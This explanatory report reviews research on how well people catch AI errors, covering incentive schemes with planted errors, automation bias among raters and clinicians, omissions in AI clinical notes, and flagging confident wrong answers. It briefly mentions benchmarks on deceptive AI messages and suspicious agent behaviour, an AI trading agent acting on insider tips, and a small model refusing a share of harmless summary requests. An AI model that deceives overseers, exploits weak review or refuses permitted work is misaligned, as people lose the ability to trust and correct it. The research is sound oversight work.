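Yin and colleagues also prove that every pay rule based only on accuracy has this problem, including bonuses that depend on a checker's overall record. For a risk-neutral checker, the minimum then grows with log(1/p), much more slowly than 1/p. But their proof applies to a single pay rule that must sustain effort at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can do better by choosing a rule for that rate.

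Suppose p is 1% and a checker handles batches of 100 outputs. The employer pays 82 if every output in the batch is correct and nothing otherwise. The checker's optimal effort is again 50%, but expected pay is only about 0.5 per output, one-hundredth of what it was before. Checking matters much more now because one missed error loses the whole payment. The drawbacks are that somebody has to establish whether all 100 outputs are right, and that a checker who makes the expected effort still earns nothing for about four batches in ten.

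According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon's argument implies that a rational firm may delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Letting the AI work alone is the most tempting option because the firm loses nothing until the AI fails. A firm can also do this unintentionally, by keeping a reviewer whose pay gives them almost no reason to check the AI's work.

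### A bonus for finding planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying people to find errors that their employer has planted. The employer replaces a random share, ρ, of the AI's outputs with wrong ones, knowing the right answers, and pays a bonus, b, for each planted error the checker corrects. Researchers use planted errors to measure catch rates, but here the errors also give checkers a reason to keep looking.

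For a risk-neutral checker in the simple model, the best effort is

e = ρ × b.

The checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and each correction earns 10, effort is 50% whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 0.1%. The average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per output, compared with the 50 needed for the same effort under ordinary accuracy pay when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The employer also has to pay for creating the planted errors.

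Planting errors works only if checkers can't tell the planted errors from real ones without doing the checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made in the past and people later corrected, because these look exactly like real errors. Altering correct outputs is easier to do at scale, but checkers may learn to recognise the alterations. A checker's effort on each ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error. If that probability falls from 5% to 4%, effort falls from 50% to 40%. If checkers can spot every planted error at a glance, they have no reason to check the rest.

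The scheme also pays checkers nothing for leaving correct work alone. Yin and colleagues' checkers never make a correct output wrong, but people like Dell'Acqua's recruiters might reject even more right answers if they earned a bonus for corrections. An employer could deduct money for each false alarm, but would have to verify some of the outputs the checker changed to find them.

The evidence for the scheme so far comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues used real survey and protein data, but their "annotators" were programs that set their effort according to the model. Combining planted errors with careful selection of which items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. The method still beat the alternatives when the annotators responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected. These results show that the scheme works if people respond to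 incentives roughly as the model assumes. Experiments with real checkers would have to establish whether they do.

### Making failures predictable

The Wharton summary also recommends AI whose strengths and weaknesses on different tasks are predictable, so that people know where to check for errors. The effort model shows how much this could help. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its errors could be anywhere. With R = 2, the checker catches 10% of them, and 4.5% of outputs contain an undetected error.

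Suppose the overall error rate is still 5%, but the checker knows that one-tenth of the outputs are wrong 45% of the time and the rest only about 0.6% of the time. The checker puts an effort of 90% into the risky tenth and almost none into the rest. Undetected errors fall to about 0.9% of all outputs, with no change in pay or in the number of errors the system makes. The checking is more burdensome overall than before, but it is concentrated on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

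## People judging AI answers, with and without AI help

People can concentrate their checking on risky outputs only if they can tell which ones are risky. Difficulty seems a natural guide, since people expect a capable model to correctly answer questions they find easy themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using several families of models and questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and converting data between formats. They compared the models' errors with people's ratings of each question's difficulty, and also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right.

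The models did better on questions that people found easier. But at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the models made some errors and people did not reliably spot them. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more post-training gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and people frequently overlooked these errors on hard questions.

In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected similar failures from four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard tasks it worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer without expressing any doubt. The researchers picked these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how often such failures occur. The best models of 2026 also make far fewer errors on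 easy questions. A reader can catch the "mummy" error by comparing the letters, but a wrong answer to a hard science question has no such obvious sign.

A failure on an easy task might warn people that an AI tool is unpredictable. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond to that warning in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned $0.50 each time it succeeded.

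The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be chance. A tool that succeeds five times in ten is worth 44% less than one that succeeds nine times in ten, but people bid only 22% less for it. With only ten examples to go on, participants could sensibly have given some weight to what they already thought of AI tools.

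### Friendly and conversational answers

A chatbot's phrasing also affects whether people believe it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar also found that a verification website could make users more sceptical. That scepticism could also lead users to doubt more correct answers.

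In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people a chatbot for finding information and tools for checking its answers. Some users always checked them and others never did. A warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but they may also have been more careful in other ways.

This split between users makes an average catch rate misleading. If half of a company's staff check everything and half check nothing, the average may look acceptable while every error that reaches the second half goes uncaught.

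### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, which models do too rarely. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects that choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details largely missing from online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

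In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The gap was larger in a replication with prepared wrong answers, at 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the other three experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
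|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In Study 3, where they were reminded of the stakes before every question, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They still lost money by listening to the AI, though they could have declined every question and lost nothing. If the figures in the last row are shares of all questions, people with AI were wrong on 76% of them and lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents.

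Study 2 also measured confidence on a 100-point scale. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and were right 10% of the time.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

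Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too poor for sensible delegation to explain these results. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who has mostly had right answers from chatbots has some reason to expect another, and a few leading models often got most of these questions right. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when an AI is wrong than of whether consulting one is foolish. As PCW Plus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* points out, the film questions also can't show whether the effect would be as large with an AI that is usually right.

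### A larger test on eight kinds of question

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 questions for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Most resembled the work of someone who oversees an AI. The models they used were right about two-thirds of the time, so following the models' advice was often the right choice.

| Source | Questions | What people had to decide |
|---|---|---|
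| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which of four statements about a culture are true |
| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies the original user preferred |
| SafeAgent | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI's last message was deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | Answers to reasoning puzzles |
| FACTS | 300 | Answers to factual questions that usually need a web search |
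| Diff-Aware | 120 | Questions about bias and fairness, based on laws and medical sources |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious |

Three people judged each question without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. In total, 416 raters made 35,613 judgments. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the committee's answer.

For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, hoping raters would weigh the alternatives rather than adopt the model's top answer.

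For the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the remaining questions for the rater to answer. It then either broke the unresolved parts down further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

### Fewer corrections with almost the same accuracy

Committees were right on 62.5% of the questions without help, 61.7% with candidate answers, and 64.5% with subtasks. These changes are small, but much larger ones appear when the questions are divided by whether the model, answering alone, was right.

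On the questions Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with its candidate answers. On the questions Gemini got wrong, committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with subtasks. On the questions the models got right, help raised committees' accuracy by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions.

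| Per 1,000 questions | Model wrong, committee right | Model right, committee right | Committee right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet (wrong on 347), no help | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| Sonnet, with candidate answers | 71 | 546 | 617 |
| Gemini (wrong on 366), no help | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| Gemini, with subtasks | 80 | 565 | 645 |

Of every thousand questions, the model and the committee were both wrong on 220 without help and on 276 with it. Sonnet's candidate answers therefore reduced the number of useful corrections by 56.

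But help also meant that people would have spoiled fewer right answers. Replacing all of Gemini's answers with those of the unaided committees would have corrected 132 errors and introduced about 140. With subtasks, the committees' answers would have corrected only 80 errors but introduced about 70, slightly improving on Gemini alone. With candidate answers, the committees would have done worse than Sonnet alone, correcting 71 errors and introducing 107.

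The lost corrections matter most if someone can tell when to trust the committee over the model. Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet and an unaided committee would be right on 78.0% of questions, compared with about 72% if the committee had seen Sonnet's candidate answers. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing, mostly based on confidence. On average, these were 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate overall, so the extra corrections from unaided people are so far mostly unrealized.

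That potential exists because people and models make different mistakes. Unaided committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions, although Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted. On reports about insider trading, people cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had wrongly called deceptive, and made the opposite mistake only twice.

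### How the help misled people

A list of candidate answers did little to help raters when the model's first choice was wrong. When another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Both offer two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The raters couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so its ranking can't have influenced them directly. The written rationales may have misled them, or the raters and the model may have found the same wrong answers plausible.

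In one question, raters judged whether an AI trading agent deceived its manager in a message it sent after buying shares on insider tips. The reference answer is "no", because the message disclosed the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet gave a case for "yes", arguing that the message tried to hide the true basis for the trade, and a case for "no", arguing that it made a partial disclosure. All three raters who saw these candidate answers chose "yes", but they were less confident than the unaided raters.

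Subtasks were supposed to give people the parts that the model was unsure about. On CulturalBench, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. In one Attune question, the subtasks included deciding which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had already filled in its preferred reply for both. All three aided raters chose that reply, while all three unaided raters had correctly chosen the other one.

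Help could also mislead people when the model's own answer was correct. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini answered correctly, but the raters saw only its subtasks, not its final answer. Each rater started from a different filled-in fact and reached a different wrong director.

Voting also improves accuracy less when raters share the same advice. On CulturalBench, individual raters were right 60.2% of the time without help and 66.9% with candidate answers, a gain of 6.7 points. When committees of three voted, the gain was only 0.6 points, from 71.0% to 71.6%. Voting removes mistakes that raters make separately, but not one that all three took from the same source. Measuring only individual raters would have greatly overstated the help's value to a committee.

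The most worrying result for safety came from committees judging detailed plans for a household robot. Unaided committees misjudged 10.3% of the unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% when they had candidate answers and 15.1% when they had subtasks. They did better on safe plans with help, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

### How far to trust the comparison

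The help may not have caused all of these differences between groups. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On SafeAgent, only 11 people made all the unaided judgments, while 21 people saw candidate answers and 43 saw subtasks. A few unusually careful people could account for much of the difference on unsafe plans.

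For questions a model got wrong, the figures measure how often raters answered correctly themselves. They aren't catch rates in the usual sense, because nobody asked raters to mark errors in a finished answer, and the unaided raters never saw the model's answer. Giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to rejecting the model's wrong one, but on an open question a rater might correctly doubt the model's answer and still give a different wrong one. The share of errors raters would have flagged could therefore be higher than these figures.

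The models that gave the help were also weaker than the models being scored. On FACTS and CulturalBench, which supply 39% of the questions, the scored models could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so some of the advice must have been wrong on questions that the scored model got right. The assistants' lack of search probably explains part of the largest loss, a fall of 26.3 points on FACTS with candidate answers. It can't explain the 6.2-point fall on Liar's Bench, where search wasn't involved. Candidate answers and subtasks also came from different models, so the study can't show which method is better.

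Shi and colleagues found and corrected two data-handling mistakes that nearly changed their conclusions. They had initially included older unaided judgments, which gave some unaided committees about seven members instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so this reversed the apparent effect of help. The program that read the answers had also silently discarded 25.8% of the unaided responses on CulturalBench but only 0.08% of the responses with subtasks.

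The choice of questions limits the results too. The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they left out those on which a test model scored 70% or more. Sonnet's error rate of 34.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often it errs in everyday work. On Attune, the right answer was the original user's preference, but raters didn't see the earlier conversation. In one case, both kinds of help steered raters away from a reply because it mentioned a film that seemed out of place, though the user had apparently brought the film up earlier.

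### An earlier study with a different result

An overlapping group of researchers had found a less harmful effect in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). They compared people with GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions, then offered people help on 191 questions where the model was least confident. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations.

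On the held-out part of this set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% with the model's suggestions, just above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points when the suggestions were right and 5.3 points when the suggestions were wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. The suggestions therefore didn't clearly help people correct the model, but they didn't make people worse at it.

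The choice of questions may explain the difference. A model may write less convincing explanations when its confidence is low, and people who were right only 28.4% of the time had few correct answers to give up. Shi and colleagues used all their questions, including many that the model got wrong with high confidence. Xu and colleagues' test set also had only 122 questions, so they could have missed a moderate loss.

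In the earlier study, subtasks helped when a question could be split into independent parts. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual searches, but it didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks led people to examine what a conversation was about and lose sight of whether the AI was behaving deceptively. Shi and colleagues had their model explain how each subtask related to the overall aim, but people still corrected fewer of its errors.

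### Help that looks for faults

People can find more errors with AI help. In OpenAI's 2024 study of AI critics for code, described earlier, contractors who worked with a critic found more bugs than contractors working alone. But as Shi and colleagues note, they did not outperform the critic alone at finding bugs, since it found about as many. The contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms, so the teams reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did.

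The critic's task was to argue against the work, whereas Shi and colleagues' assistants argued for answers. When Sonnet was wrong, its help usually included the wrong answer and a reason to believe it. A critic that finds a real bug gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the code, and the reviewer can check it by reading the line in question or running the program. A claim that a message was "partial disclosure" is much harder to check.

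The participants' goals also differed. The contractors knew they were looking for bugs, while Shi and colleagues' raters were trying to answer a question and found the model's answer a convenient place to start. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither shows whether a critic would have helped on Shi and colleagues' questions. A critic with the same blind spots as the model would miss the errors that people most need to find.

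Another option is to show people the evidence but withhold the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own answer before showing any advice, which would record their independent judgment and make any later change visible. This would take longer, but in Shi and colleagues' data, large increases in time spent didn't consistently improve accuracy.

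## Clinicians reviewing text written by AI

Doctors who check AI-written text know the subject and know that a mistake can injure somebody, so they should be better checkers than volunteers answering questions about films. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help staff answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The main safeguard is that a clinician reads each draft before sending it.

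### Planted errors in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 fictitious patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one missed a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child.

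In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed drafts written by AI, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and roughly 15% of all replies went out with one of these errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how carefully its doctors check drafts.

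In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound, which would be the automation complacency described earlier. That is plausible, but every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts, so the study can't show whether a worse system would have kept them more alert. It also can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes on their own, because nobody answered without a draft.

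### A child with signs of ketoacidosis

The diabetes message shows how a draft can mislead a competent reader. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body break down fat so quickly that acids build up in the blood. The condition can be fatal without prompt treatment, but it often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach virus.

The message described a child with textbook signs of the condition, but the AI's draft dismissed the illness as a stomach bug and gave generic advice about stomach viruses. That advice could be sound for a child with a virus, so a doctor checking the reply sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct. To catch the error, the doctor had to go back to the original message, work out what else could explain the symptoms, and notice that the reply didn't mention it.

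Five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission. The other 15 would have left the family with advice for the wrong illness. Some of them might have thought of diabetes if they had read the message before seeing a plausible answer, but the study didn't test that.

### Faulty advice during diagnosis

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

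Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given faulty advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

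Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

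Advice that is usually right can still improve doctors' answers overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

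| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing it | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions. The doctors were right less often, even with its help, much like Dell'Acqua's recruiters. When CORA was wrong, none of the doctors who started with a wrong answer ended with a right one.

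Citations seem to have made wrong advice more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may explain only part of this gap, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and a doctor who was already half persuaded may have read the sources generously.

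Harmful advice also gets past clinicians in real use. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation.

### Invented details and omissions in notes

Clinical notes have two main kinds of error. Some notes include events that didn't happen or details that belong to somebody else. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Other notes leave out something the doctor or patient said.

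In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), doctors assessed 356 AI drafts of their own visit notes. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Potentially serious omissions appeared in 2% and potentially serious hallucinations in 2.5%. The doctors could report only what they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. Fox and colleagues, whose audit of three AI scribes appears earlier, found omissions in 15.4% of notes.

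Rates per sentence are much lower. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues, some of whom have ties to a vendor, in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of model-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences, and 3.45% of the transcript sentences had been omitted. A note has many sentences, so even these rates can leave a sizeable share of notes with at least one error.

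Summaries of long records may be less reliable. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool from Epic, which makes hospital record software, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automated detector split 671 of the tool's summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% as hallucinated. Doctors had checked the detector on five other summaries and disagreed with it on about nine of 295 claims, or 3%. If the same share of disagreement held across all 671 summaries, the true rate could be from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to 15%, if every one was a miss, but five summaries are too few to make that range reliable.

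On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital records are repetitive, so it didn't necessarily leave out 94% of what mattered. But the detector started from claims in the summary, so it couldn't count an allergy that the summary never mentioned. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning, so what a doctor learns may depend on which version they read.

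### Why omissions are harder to catch

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe whose note omits the instruction to get emergency help if the chest pain comes back. Everything else in the note may be correct. If a scribe invents an examination, a reader can check it against the recording of the visit, but nothing in this note prompts anyone to look for the missing instruction.

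AI checkers have great difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of notes that differed by one removed, added or altered fact, and tested whether a judging model scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

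Detection improved when the model had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, whereas changing the judge's wording didn't make detection usable. The more sensitive of two such listing methods flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A clinician could work the same way, but going through the whole consultation again would take up much of the time the scribe saved.

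The evidence on whether people find omissions harder to spot is less clear. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, and suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. But Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as plain errors. That study used only four faulty drafts, too few to settle the question, and a misspelled drug name is also easy to miss.

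*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. The six omitted items were also missing from notes that the doctors had written by hand in 21 of 36 cases. The study suggests that these details weren't very important. Doctors may also forget the same details that the AI omits, which would make them poor at noticing its omissions.

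A narrow request can cause a model to omit an urgent finding. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each combined a lung nodule with a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models nearly always reported the urgent one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the urgent finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. A doctor who asks only about the nodule may well be thinking only of the nodule when reading the answer.

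### How far experts agree on what is an error

All of these rates depend on someone deciding what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues replayed hospital stays to AI systems step by step, and an AI judge flagged decisions that seemed to need correcting. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds each rated the same 50 flagged decisions. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was weak on whether there was an error at all (0.28), weaker on whether the decision could seriously or moderately harm the patient (0.16), and close to chance on whether it was unacceptable (0.04).

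Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa, used earlier for two raters, to larger groups. It is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the average share of rater pairs who agree on a case and C is the share expected by chance. For yes-or-no ratings, if y is the overall share of "yes" answers, C = y² + (1 − y)².

Suppose that ten annotators rate 60 suspected errors. On 40 of them, eight annotators say "error", and on the other 20, only two do. Ten annotators form 45 pairs, and 28 + 1 = 29 of those pairs agree on each item, so the observed agreement (A) is 64.4%. Overall, 60% of the answers are "error", so the agreement expected by chance (C) is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. Kappa is (0.644 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.26, which is close to the pilot's figure. In this example, the number of errors depends heavily on the rule for counting them.

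| What counts as an error (invented example) | Errors among 60 cases |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator says so | 60 |
| Most annotators say so | 40 |
| One annotator, working alone, says so | 36 on average |
| All ten say so | 0 |

Catch rates also depend on which cases count as errors. If the majority's view is the standard, a careful clinician who judges cases as these annotators do will catch 80% of the 40 errors, even though the clinician overlooked nothing. If all 60 cases counted as errors, the same clinician's catch rate would be 60%.

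The pilot may understate how often clinicians agree in general, because it included only decisions a judge had already flagged, which left out many clearly acceptable ones. For their main results, Chen and colleagues used three annotators per decision and sent large disagreements to senior doctors. This confirmed an error in 84 of 150 flagged cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite similar trouble in an audit of 124 consultations, where three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's flags were meaningful.

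This problem affects Biro and colleagues' catch rate less because they knew in advance which drafts were faulty, and few doctors would defend a reply that missed ketoacidosis. Auditors of ordinary notes don't know in advance which ones contain errors. One vendor's comparison, cited in Fox and colleagues' scribe audit, found errors in 24.4% of AI notes when an automated reviewer was used and in 6.2% when clinicians worked unaided.

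### Notes written without AI, and time saved

Clinicians' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues' benchmark study compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The most common discrepancies were missing facts. The standard is strict, since a good note can leave out much of what people said.

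Direct comparisons still tend to favour notes written by people. In a vendor's study cited in the scribe audit, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. In another comparison cited in the audit, blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes lower on every measure than notes from 18 human note-takers.

Drafted replies save a modest amount of time. Researchers at New York University found that drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

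Clinicians also ignore most drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. If clinicians mostly discard the bad drafts, the messages patients receive will contain fewer errors than the drafts. But clinicians may be more likely to keep a draft that reads well, like the one about the stomach virus.

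## Apple's on-device model and automatic ways to flag wrong answers

A doctor sees an AI draft before it goes out, but many phone apps show a model's answer directly to the user, so an automatic way to flag wrong answers would be especially useful in those apps. Since 2025, Apple has let developers build apps on a language model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested whether a user or a small developer could tell when this model was wrong in their August 2026 audit, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*.

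### Reliable on some tasks and not on others

The auditors asked the model 110 questions built on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. The right response is to decline or point out the mistake. The model did so 31% of the time. The other 69% of the time, it gave an answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. The model was able to refuse, since it also turned down 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarise emails, news and technical posts. Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference to these refusals.

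An AI judge found 86% of the model's summaries faithful to the original, the best result among four small models. The refusals and the faithful summaries add up to more than 100%, so the 86% is presumably a share of the summaries the model wrote. The last column of the table uses that assumption.

| Model | False premises answered confidently | Summary requests refused | Summaries faithful | Requests that got a faithful summary |
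|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, about 3B | 69% | 18% | 86% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% | 0% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 0% | 74% | 74% |
| Ministral 3B | 7% | 0% | 68% | 68% |

Apple's model wrote the most faithful summaries, but someone who needed a summary would have done better with Gemma. The comparison is a little uneven because the other three models ran on a hosted service. Also, no person checked the summaries.

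Apple (2025) warns developers that the model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" and recommends it for work such as summarising and extracting information. The 69% is a good estimate of what happens when a developer ignores that advice, but a poor guide to how well the model does its intended work.

It may also be out of date. In June 2026 Apple announced a new 3-billion-parameter model. Apple's graders preferred the new model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version they tested.

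### Do wrong answers look different?

Users could protect themselves from confident errors if those errors looked different from right answers. Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence. They measured 15 features visible to users, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether an answer was right.

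Its AUROC was 0.55, where random guessing would score 0.5. A more flexible classifier reached 0.57.

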